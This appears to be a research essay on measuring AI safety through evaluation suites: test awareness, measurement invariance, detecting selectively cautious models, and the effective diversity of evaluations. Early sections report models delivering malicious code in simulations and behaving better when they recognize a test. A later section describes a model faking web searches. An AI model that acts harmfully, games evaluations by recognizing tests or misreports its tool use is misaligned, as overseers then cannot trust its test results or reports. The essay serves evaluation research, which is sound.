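The improvement between models in UK AISI's 100 scenarios is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, and identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than greater awareness of being tested. As with the fifty clean tests, running more scenarios of the same kind would not settle which of these explains Opus 5.5's result.

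GPT-6 Astra complicates the simple version of the argument. It nearly always recognized the simulator, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. A model that knows the internet is fake, but not that someone is judging its conduct, may conclude that an attack is harmless and behave worse than it would in real use. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it recreated its own incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and in every case they did so only after stating that the setting was simulated.

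When a model recognizes every test in a suite as a test, the suite's results can therefore shift in either direction, depending on what the model has recognized. Averaging won't cancel the two effects unless they happen to balance. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this in real use too, as Mythos 5 did when its targets were real people.

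### Recognizing many tests together

None of these studies measures how often a model recognizes several different tests together, compared with how often it would if it recognized each one independently. EvalDetectBench reports an average for each benchmark, which isn't enough to make that comparison. If a model recognizes each of two tests 80% of the time, it could recognize both anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time, and independence would give 64%. The possible difference from independence is much larger with fifty tests. A model that recognizes each test 80% of the time would recognize all fifty about once in 70,000 attempts if recognition were independent, but 80% of the time if it recognized them all by the same artifact.

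UK AISI's data could provide part of the answer. GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs. The remaining 11% might be scattered across all the scenarios or concentrated in a few where the simulation is harder to detect. If they are scattered, that would suggest the model has a small chance of missing the simulation in any scenario. If they are concentrated, evaluators could study those scenarios and build others like them.

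## Measurement invariance between tests and real use

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, and it behaves safely 95% of the time in tests, it will do so less often in real use. Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to different groups of people. Two equally anxious people may get different scores because a question means something different to each of them. A questionnaire that avoids this has *measurement invariance*. The usual checks for it can't detect a distortion that affects every question equally.

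### Meredith's condition

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply to language models a definition that the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993. A measure is invariant if, at every level of the trait,

distribution of results, given the trait and the group = distribution of results, given the trait

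A test is measurement invariant if, once we know a person's trait, knowing their group doesn't change which results we expect. For a safety suite, models take the place of people, and the two groups are models in tests and models in real use. The trait is how safely a model tends to behave when people are using it. The suite is invariant if a model with a given tendency would get the same results in both settings, apart from chance.

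Researchers often check this with a *factor model*, which treats each result as a straight-line function of the trait and lets the line differ between groups:

result = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the expected result for a model with an average level of the trait. The loading is how much the result changes when the trait changes by one unit. An evaluation with an intercept of 80% and a loading of 1 gives a result of about 85% for a model that is 5 points safer than average.

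There are four levels of invariance, and each adds a condition to the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in tests and real use | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which trait each evaluation reflects | In tests, reporting a failed check depends on honesty. In real use the accounting software is harder to operate, so it depends mostly on skill. |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Two models that differ by 20 points in real use differ by only 5 in tests. |
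| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Every model scores 15 points higher in tests when the company in the scenario is obviously invented. |
| Strict | The amount of noise as well | Results scatter more in real use because people's requests vary more. |

Analysts fit the four versions of the model in turn and check whether each new condition makes the fit noticeably worse. For example, in *Comparisons of the Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance*, a study of anxious children with and without autism, a drop of less than 0.01 in a common fit index counted as acceptable.

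The level of invariance a team needs depends on its claim. Metric invariance is enough for comparing correlations across groups, according to *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*. To infer a real-use rate from a test result, a team also needs scalar invariance, though a ranking of models can still hold without it if the shift between test and real use is the same for every model. Unequal noise makes one setting's results less precise, but it doesn't bias the average.

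### Differential item functioning

Invariance can also fail for a single item. In *differential item functioning* (DIF), groups respond differently to an item even when their members have the same level of the trait. Psychologists distinguish DIF from *impact*, a real difference in the trait between groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews methods for finding items with DIF.

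Suppose newer models refuse more harmful requests than older ones. If they are safer, the difference is impact. But if they refuse one request far more often than their other answers would predict, perhaps because it appeared in a well-known paper, that item shows DIF. DIF can be the same size at every level of the trait or vary with it. For example, it would vary if a clue made unsafe models behave better but left safe ones unchanged.

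DIF is a reason to review an item, not proof that the item is bad. Wallin and Huang note that differences favoring opposite groups can offset each other in the total score, while small differences favoring the same group can add up.

### Fifteen points on every evaluation

Suppose being tested raises a model's rate of safe behavior by 15 percentage points on every evaluation. A model that behaves safely 80% of the time in real use then averages 95% in tests. With 40 evaluations of 100 independent items each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.3% to 95.7%. With 4,000 evaluations, it runs from 94.93% to 95.07%. In both cases, the estimated misbehavior rate is 5%, while the true rate in real use is 20%.

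Evaluators with only test results can't check for invariance between tests and real use. They usually have results from several models, so they might compare models that recognize tests with models that don't. Suppose both groups are safe 80% of the time in real use, but the models that recognize tests score 95% on every evaluation and the others score 80%. We would expect the same scores if the first group were 15 points safer in real use and no model recognized the tests.

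The factor model shows why the two explanations fit equally well:

intercept + 15 + loading × trait = intercept + loading × (trait + 15/loading)

The left side adds 15 points to the intercept, while the right side raises the trait. If all the evaluations have the same loading, a single change in the trait produces the same shift on all of them. Invariance tests normally allow the average trait to differ between groups, because researchers often want to measure that difference. The tests therefore attribute the 15 points to the trait, and the suite passes even at the scalar level. If the loadings differ, the tests can detect part of an equal shift on every evaluation, but they can't detect a shift proportional to the loadings.

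UK AISI faced this difficulty in practice when newer Claude models attacked less often in its scenarios but also recognized the tests more often.

Wallin and Huang derive the same result for item response models and show that only comparisons between items avoid the problem. If one item shifts by 15 points and another by 5, the 10-point difference is detectable, but the data don't show which item caused it. If both shift by 15, the difference is zero and the shift goes undetected. Invariance tests can therefore detect evaluations that shift differently from the rest, but not a shift that they all share.

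Some methods get around this by assuming that few items are affected. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls the detection of DIF "an ill-posed problem" unless researchers know that certain items are unaffected or make such an assumption. One such method chooses the explanation with the smallest sum of absolute item shifts. When the loadings are equal, this amounts to treating the median shift as a real difference in the trait.

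That works if most evaluations are sound, but it can go badly wrong if most of them are recognizable tests. Suppose four evaluations shift by 15 points, while a fifth doesn't shift because its designers built it from real conversations:

| Explanation | Shift on evaluations 1–4 | Shift on evaluation 5 | Difference in trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | +15 | 0 | 0 |
| Median shift treated as real | 0 | −15 | +15 |
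| Evaluation 5 treated as sound | +15 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. The median method flags the fifth evaluation as faulty, and a team that dropped it would lose its only accurate measurement.

### What could serve as an anchor

An *anchor* is an item that researchers treat as working the same way in both groups, which lets them place the other items on a common scale. In the last example, the fifth evaluation is a good anchor. In an example by Wallin and Huang, three of five items are sound, but choosing one of the other two as the anchor makes all three look faulty. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that bad anchors produce more false alarms and make real DIF harder to detect.

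Running the same model under two framings partly separates the effect of being tested from the model's underlying tendency. That tendency is the same in both, so any average difference must come from the framing, even if the framing affects every item. Garg and colleagues used this comparison to measure the effect of telling models about a safety evaluation. But if the model recognizes both versions as tests, any shift they share cancels out, so measuring how far test behavior differs from behavior in real use requires data from real use.

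*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses OpenAI data to compare how often models misbehave in tests and in real use. The researchers took conversations from a deployed model, removed the last response from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. GPT-5 then graded the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers graded the new model's real conversations in the same way. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

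The simulated conversations looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The six groups included alignment tests, coding tasks and math problems, so a varied suite can still consist almost entirely of tests the model recognizes. These results don't show whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

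For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation probably reflects large, stable differences between kinds of misbehavior, because assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was at least as accurate overall. But when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of prompts that had previously caused misbehavior.

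Williams and colleagues also fitted a line relating earlier models' results on that standard set to their rates in real use, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rates from its test results. The simulation beat this method in six of nine categories. The method assumes that the gap between tests and real use stays the same from one model to the next, which is doubtful if newer models are better at recognizing tests.

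Testing with real conversations doesn't remove every source of error. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one.

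The same graders also scored behavior before and after release, so any misbehavior they missed both times would not show up as a prediction error. Using real traffic can bring the test setting closer to real use, but it doesn't show whether the graders are accurate.

A simulation of one million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Most outside evaluators have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, which is above chance but far from reliable. WildChat may work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI, because its conversations come from ChatGPT.

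### Studies of invariance in language models

Most studies of invariance in language models vary the context around a question rather than comparing tests with real use. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill the blank with "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." In some versions, an earlier sentence used a pronoun for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

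This irrelevant pronoun strongly affected the answers of all five open-weight models. Without the extra sentence, the choices of four models correlated with common gender stereotypes, but nearly all of these correlations disappeared when it was added. A bias benchmark that used only isolated sentences would have been misleading about how the models behave in even slightly longer text.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether the pronoun simply pushed a fixed tendency one way or the other, and found that it didn't in 19% to 52% of template pairs, depending on the model. The dependence on context remained after they accounted for its direct effect on each answer, and copying the earlier pronoun couldn't explain it. The affected pairs also differed considerably between models, so no single correction would fix the benchmark. In the 15-point example, by contrast, one correction would fix everything,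 but the test data isn't enough to identify it. The study's results come from one narrow task and models of up to about 20 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to safety scenarios.

Changing the context can affect a model's answers far more than rewording the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare pairs of countries on six qualities, such as beauty and life expectancy, in five contexts, including news and school. Rewording the question made a statistically significant difference in 3 of 30 combinations of context and quality, while changing the context did so in 31 of 60 comparisons. If safety scenarios behave similarly, a team that rewords its templates many times within one setting could get consistent results that change when the setting changes.

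A test framing may also change some parts of an answer and not others. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B on matched tasks written in the style of an exam or of ordinary work. The exam style made the model's reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, but improved accuracy little or inconsistently. On code repair tasks, it improved the formatting but not the repairs. The two styles would therefore produce different scores on an evaluation of formatting but not on one of the repairs. The study tested one model, mostly on tasks unrelated to safety.

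Psychological tests written for people provide a clearer example of failed invariance. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times, including an item on whether the respondent is "inventive". In people, this item's loading on open-mindedness is 0.60, so the trait explains about 36% of the variance in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. The item isn't a good indicator of whatever the questionnaire measures in GPT-4.

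*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in related tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women. The questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as they do in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more of that bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

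Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't. If so, many of the questions share a clue that changes the answers, much as in the 15-point example. The problem was visible only in the comparison with outside behavior, not in the correlations among the questionnaires. The tasks are also limited, because each covers only one way a model might be biased.

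### Improbable patterns of answers

Invariance tests compare groups, but evaluators often want to know whether one model's answers are trustworthy. *Person-fit statistics* check whether a respondent's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible given its overall ability. Schools have used them to look for cheating, because a student who misses easy questions but answers hard ones correctly may have seen some of the answers.

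Suppose two models each pass two of four items, and models of their ability pass those items 95%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. The first model passes only the two easy items, which has a probability of about 41%. The second passes only the two hard ones, which has a probability of 0.04%. Their scores are the same, but the second model's pattern is about a thousand times less likely. A common person-fit statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability and compares it with the value expected for a model of that ability.

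Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench. They told models, on either every item or only some, that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. At a threshold that wrongly flags about one in ten ordinary models, l_z caught around nine in ten runs with the instruction on some items, but only about a third of runs with it on every item. A model that becomes more cautious on every item looks much like one that is naturally cautious, so the common shift is a problem here too.

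Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught most of the runs that l_z missed. The earlier results are a valid baseline only if the model wasn't already behaving differently in tests than in real use when they were collected. If a new model has recognized every test since its first evaluation, both checks could miss the difference.

False alarms also limit what a flag can show. If 5 of 100 models are selectively cautious, the method would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag nine or ten others, so a flag is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also note that they prompted their models to behave differently, and that models capable of scheming might vary their answers in ways that are harder to detect.

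### Whether the methods suit language models

Psychologists can calibrate a questionnaire on thousands of people, but AI researchers rarely have results from more than a few hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and estimated how sharply each item separated safe models from unsafe ones. On AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest estimates in one half kept only 28% of that estimated sharpness in the other. Adding assumptions that discouraged extreme estimates raised this to 68%. An apparent difference between items, or between groups of models, could therefore easily be due to which models happened to be in the sample.

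The models aren't independent draws from a population either. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from very few pretrained models. The formula for clustered items also applies to clustered models. If 200 models come from 20 families of ten, and results within a family correlate at 0.5, they provide about as much information as 36 independent models.

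It isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues treated repeated answers from GPT-4 as a population, but those answers vary mostly through random sampling, whereas people differ in lasting ways. Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis because they saw no agreed way to construct a sample of models. These problems weaken any claim that a suite has passed an invariance test, particularly if the test used only a few related models.

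They matter less for experiments on one model. As Sühr and colleagues note, researchers can change a model's context and rerun it with no memory of the previous attempt, which is impossible with people. To measure how much a test framing changes a particular model's behavior, a team needs a good sample of tasks and at least one framing that the model treats as real use, but not a population of models.

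Real use changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehavior varied more over a single model's lifetime than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. An anchor taken from last year's conversations may therefore be out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

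## How to estimate the effective diversity of an evaluation suite

The effective number of evaluations in a suite depends on how their errors correlate, and evaluators can calculate an error only when they already know how a model behaves. They therefore have to try the suite on models with known behavior and assume that it errs in similar ways on new ones. A team could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim that the suite should support, and decide what counts as one observation.
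2. Record each evaluation's facets, such as its author, template, judge and response format.
3. Collect *reference cases*, which are models or transcripts whose true behavior the team knows.
4. Run the suite on the reference cases and subtract the true value from each result.
5. Estimate how the errors correlate across cases, with an interval.
6. Leave out one author, judge or template at a time, and check whether the rest of the suite agrees with it.

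None of the studies covered here takes all six steps with a safety suite, but several take some of them.

### The claim and the unit of analysis

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they uncover. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes treating red teaming as a way to estimate a stated quantity, and that estimate depends on an explicit threat model. "The model is honest" is too vague to test this way. "The model misreports a failed check in fewer than 1% of bookkeeping tasks" is specific enough, because the misreporting rate has a true value that an evaluation can miss by some number of percentage points.

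The natural unit for a claim about a rate is one model's rate of one behavior, so thirty reference models provide thirty errors per evaluation. A team studying only judges can use single transcripts instead.

A unit that is too broad can hide failures. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven defects, one at a time, in an airline's customer-service agent. A suite counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. A generated suite of 90 scenarios detected one defect, and a set of 50 handwritten tasks detected none.

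One defect removed the agent's tool for canceling reservations. The intact agent had passed three handwritten tasks that needed this tool, and the defective agent failed all three. But total passes rose from 25 to 27 because changes on unrelated tasks outweighed the loss. Even without those changes, the defect could have lowered the pass rate by at most 6 points, too little to count as a detection. When Yadav later scored only the tasks that involved the tool, the defect was obvious.

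### Recording the facets

With a table of facets, a team can compare pairs of evaluations that share a facet, such as the judge, with pairs that don't. If errors correlate at 0.6 when the judge is shared and 0.2 when it isn't, changing the judge may be worthwhile. But pairs that share a judge may also share a template, and the team needs a crossed design, which runs each judge with each template, to separate the two effects.

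The table should include each scenario's source. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, combines scenarios from two automated tools, Petri and Bloom, with handwritten ones based partly on documented incidents.

The facet that looks most important may not produce the most variety in results. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) had several language models write tests for web software and compared the types of failure the tests triggered. On one application, test sets from different models with the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.36, where 1 means identical types of failure. Sets from the same model with different prompts overlapped by only 0.19. One tightly structured prompt led every model to trigger exactly the same failures. But low overlap isn't always a good sign. Under another prompting method, the overlap was zero partly because one model's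 tests triggered no failures.

Yadav's results also suggest that variety helps only when it matches the defect. Suites of 30 routine requests detected none of the seven defects. Suites of the same size that also included edge cases detected a defect in 6 of 140 trials. In five of those six, the defect was that the agent transferred every customer to a human, which unusual requests were more likely to reveal. Adding more customer personas had no clear benefit. The experiments were small and used a single model as the agent, the customers and the judge.

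### Reference cases and their limits

Researchers can create reference cases by deliberately changing a model's behavior. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with altered versions that no longer refuse harmful requests because the internal direction behind refusals was removed. On eight Norwegian safety scenarios, with sufficiently capable auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model scored as safer than a random run of the altered one 89% to 100% of the time.

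Gautam and colleagues also varied the auditor and judge. They measured each factor's effect as its share of the variation in scores that remains after setting aside the other two factors, so the three effects can add up to more than 1. The tested model had the largest effect (0.52 out of a maximum of 1), but the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25) mattered too. When they added a stronger model as auditor and judge, the auditor's effect rose to 0.39. They stress that passing their checks doesn't show that the scores reflect safety in real use.

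Comparing a model with a version whose refusals have been removed is little help in estimating error correlation, because the difference is so obvious. If every evaluation distinguishes the two versions, there are few errors to correlate. The comparison also shows which version should score as less safe, but not by how much. A team that wants to estimate rates needs graded cases, such as models trained to misreport 2%, 5% and 10% of failed checks.

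The reference cases should also include safe models. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign that elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If it instead elicited harm from 85% of safe models, finding nothing would raise those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A team that tried the campaign only on unsafe models would see the same 90% success rate in both cases.

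Planted behavior may differ from the behavior that evaluators worry about. Researchers can plant only failures they have thought of. Also, a model trained to misreport checks may do so even when it recognizes a test, while a model that misbehaves for its own reasons might then behave well. The planted cases would therefore leave out evaluation awareness as a common cause of missed failures, and the suite would appear to provide more independent information than it does.

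Failures found in real use are more realistic, but they include only those that somebody noticed. If a company searches its logs with the same judge that scores its suite, the misleading omissions that the judge misses never become reference cases. Developers may also have written some evaluations in response to the same failures, which makes the suite look better at catching failures than it is. A team can reduce this second problem by setting some failures aside before anyone writes evaluations based on them.

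Measuring error correlation on several kinds of reference case provides a partial check. If errors correlate at 0.2 on planted behaviors but at 0.6 on failures from real use, the team should be wary of relying on the lower figure. Similar figures would be reassuring, but the correlation could still be different for the failures that matter most.

### From errors to correlations

Suppose a team knows how often each of five reference models misreports its work. Evaluations A and B share a judge, while C uses a script that compares reports with records:

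| Reference model | True rate (%) | Error of A (points) | Error of B (points) | Error of C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −3 | −2 | +3 |
| 2 | 15 | −3 | −5 | +1 |
| 3 | 20 | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| 4 | 25 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| 5 | 30 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

A's and B's errors correlate at 0.79, and neither correlates with C's errors. The three correlations average 0.26, so Kish's formula gives an effective number of about 2.0. The team also has to report the average errors, because a correlation does not reflect any error that is the same in every case. A and B both read 4 points too low on average, and the average of all three evaluations reads 2.7 points too low.

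Five cases are far too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual 95% interval for the estimate of 0.79 runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. With fifty cases and the same estimate, it would run from 0.65 to 0.87.

A team can *bootstrap* the effective number to get an interval for it. The team draws a new set of reference cases from the original ones, with replacement, recalculates the effective number, and repeats this thousands of times. Kohli did this with 1,000 items and obtained an interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for the nine judges. That narrow interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items, so the effective number for a different panel of judges could fall outside it.

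If several cases come from one model, the team should resample whole models rather than individual cases. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 703 pairs formed from only 38 models. They resampled the 38 models because two pairs that share a model don't provide independent evidence.

Chance variation between runs lowers the measured correlation, so the team should repeat each evaluation as often in the reference runs as in the real suite. This variation can be large. When Yadav reran the tasks that needed the cancellation tool, the intact agent failed two of the three it had originally passed.

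Published figures can make results look steadier than they are. Gautam and colleagues report that for ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs was within 0.9 points of it. But the two averages have to be close because those nine runs are among the ten. If the runs are independent, the same data imply that a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from the long-run average.

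### Leaving out one level of a facet

A team can test its estimate by comparing the results of one author's evaluations with those of the rest of the suite. Suppose evaluations by three authors give a misbehavior rate of 4%, with a standard error of 0.6 points, and those by a fourth author give 9%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the choice of author made no difference, the two results would typically differ by about 1 point. They differ by 5 points, so the suite's standard error is too small unless it includes variation between authors. The same check works for judges, templates and formats.

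On a new model, this comparison shows that the authors' results disagree, but not which result is right. On reference cases, the team can also see which result is closer to the truth, and whether the error it predicted from three authors' tests matches the error on the fourth author's tests. Neither comparison reveals a flaw that all the authors' tests share, such as one caused by using the same judge.

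### Four measures of the effective number

Researchers summarize a table of correlations in several ways. For k evaluations with equal variances, four measures are:

- *Kish's effective number* is k² divided by the sum of all the entries in the correlation table, including the 1s on its diagonal.
- *The count divided by the largest eigenvalue* is k/λ, where λ is the variance along the direction in which the standardized errors vary most.
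- *The participation ratio* is k² divided by the sum of the squared entries.
- *The value under optimal weights* is the variance of one evaluation divided by the lowest variance that any weighted average of the suite can reach.

They can give very different answers:

| Suite | Kish | Count ÷ largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine identical evaluations and one independent one | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 2 |
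| Ten evaluations, all correlations 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Two evaluations with a correlation of −0.5 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |

If a suite has nine identical evaluations and one independent one, a plain average gives the identical ones 90% of the weight, so the suite is barely better than a single evaluation. The best weighting gives half the weight to the independent evaluation and half to the nine together, which makes the suite equivalent to two independent evaluations.

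Kish's measure is the right one for a plain average. The participation ratio squares the correlations, so it understates the effect of moderate ones. When every correlation is 0.4, the participation ratio can rise to 6.25 as a suite grows, while Kish's measure can't exceed 2.5. For Kohli's nine judges, Kish's measure gives 2.18 and the largest eigenvalue gives 2.16, but the published average and spread of the correlations imply a participation ratio of about 3.9. Squaring also removes the sign, so the participation ratio treats errors that cancel as duplicates.

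The participation ratio is still useful for finding redundant tests. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) calculated it for the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard and got 1.7. Removing the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro changed the figure by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30. The calculation used scores, not errors, so it doesn't show how much error averaging the benchmarks would remove.

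Small samples distort the participation ratio. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that noise inflates eigenvalues when there are about as many benchmarks as models, and proposes keeping only eigenvalues too large to be due to chance. Sha and Zhao give a baseline for unrelated results, equal to the number of tests times the number of models, divided by the sum of the two numbers. Forty evaluations with fully independent errors would therefore have a participation ratio of about 13 with 20 reference models and 33 with 200. The ratio can also be too high on real pass-or-fail data. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had a ratio of 29, but only eight or nine dimensions were distinguishable from chance.

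Optimal weights offer the largest potential gain, but a team has to estimate them from the same few reference cases. They also minimize variance, not bias, so they can give heavy weight to an evaluation that is consistently wrong. Simpler weights may not help much either. When Kohli gave more weight to accurate judges, the panel recovered little of the accuracy it had lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

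A safer compromise is to average the evaluations within each group that shares a judge or template, and then average the groups. In the suite with nine duplicates, this gives the optimal value of 2. The same idea applies to coverage. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) notes that equal weights on its 12 benchmarks give pointing at objects twice the weight of spatial reasoning in videos, because two of the benchmarks test pointing.

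### What one different evaluation is worth

Take the earlier example of a hundred evaluations, each with a standard deviation of 10 points and error correlations of 0.4. Their average has a standard error of 6.4 points, and no number of similar evaluations can bring it below 6.3. A single test of a different kind can:

| Addition to the hundred evaluations | Standard error with optimal weights |
|---|---|
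| Nothing | 6.4 |
| A hundred more of the same kind | 6.3 |
| One independent test, standard deviation 10 | 5.4 |
| One independent test, standard deviation 20 | 6.1 |
| One test with correlations of 0.2 with the others, standard deviation 10 | 6.0 |

If the existing average has variance V and the new, independent test has variance W, then

lowest combined variance = VW / (V + W)

Here V is 40.6 and W is 100, which gives a variance of 28.9, or a standard error of 5.4. The new test gets V/(V + W) of the weight, or 29%. It can bring the standard error below the floor of 6.3 because its own error doesn't include the part that the others share. Even a test half as precise would improve the suite more than a hundred additional copies would.

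The team gets this benefit only if it gives the new test enough weight. In a plain average of all 101 evaluations, the new test has a weight of 1% and the standard error is still 6.3.

A different test may have its own bias. If the independent test with a standard deviation of 10 also read 10 points too high, it would raise the weighted average by 2.9 points, and the typical total error would be 6.1. If the original suite is unbiased, adding the test would still reduce the error as long as the test's bias was below about 12 points. If the original suite is biased, the new test's larger weight can also reduce that bias, unless the test is biased in the same direction.

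### Varied text does not mean varied errors

Comparing texts is much easier than finding reference cases. A language model can convert each scenario into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes one widely used summary, the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023. After dividing the eigenvalues of the similarity table by their total, so that they add up to 1,

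Vendi score = exp(−sum of each eigenvalue × its logarithm)

The score is 1 if all the items are identical and n if all n are completely dissimilar. Nine identical texts and one unrelated text have a score of 1.38.

*Video-Index* (2026) applied this score to video benchmarks and found that a sample of 200 items typically contained the equivalent of only 32 distinct ones. The paper calls this result an "effective size". It is useful for spotting near-duplicates, but it isn't the effective number of evaluations. A scenario about accounts and one about a pharmacy's stock may have dissimilar texts, but their errors will be correlated if one judge misses omissions in both. A judge and a script may also make independent errors when they score the same scenario, even though the text is identical.

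Researchers often use embeddings to support claims of diversity. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) measures how varied its discovered failures are by clustering embeddings of the inputs and responses. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues generated harmful online comments and found them about as diverse as human-curated collections, based partly on distances between embeddings. Four detection systems recognized only 13.5% of the comments on average, so an evaluation that relied on any of the four would have undercounted the harmful comments, however varied their wording.

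Tieman and Markou provide the most direct test of whether distance between embeddings predicts independent errors. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much more often than chance each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks. On their scale, this excess averaged 0.141 for the models with the most similar embeddings and 0.139 for those with the least similar.

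A better measure uses how well a program can compress two models' answers together, after removing the part that depends only on how often each character appears. Shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. After adjusting for capability and embeddings, the measure's rank correlation with shared failure was only −0.22, too weak to replace measuring errors directly.

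Their study compares models, not tests, and all the pairs had fairly similar embeddings, which would make a relationship harder to detect. But Sha and Zhao found a similar result for test items. One hundred BigCodeBench tasks that all used the same software library had a participation ratio of about 18, compared with 19 for tasks drawn from seven libraries. Whether two tasks used the same libraries barely predicted whether the same models would pass them.

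The evidence for text similarity is better in questionnaires for people. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) cites earlier studies that found a systematic relationship between how similar two questions are and how strongly people's answers to them correlate. However, correlated answers are not the same as correlated errors. The relationship may also depend on the model used to measure similarity. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for grouping questions by their embeddings, advises researchers to check whether their results hold across embedding models.

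Software testers have had a similar debate about how to test neural networks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argued that diverse inputs help find more faults, and found that standard coverage measures were unrelated to faults. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) reported shortcomings in the diversity measures too, and recommended testing inputs on which the network seems likely to fail.

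Text similarity is a reasonable way to remove near-copies before running a suite. A team still needs cases with known answers to find out whether the remaining tests err independently.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine test results with other kinds of evidence, such as monitoring records or an analysis of the model's internals. These have no common scale, so they can't be averaged.

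The effect of dependence varies with the structure of the argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion, because 0.993 to the power 7 is about 0.95. If they would all fail together or not at all, 95% confidence in each would be enough, so this kind of dependence helps when every component must be true.

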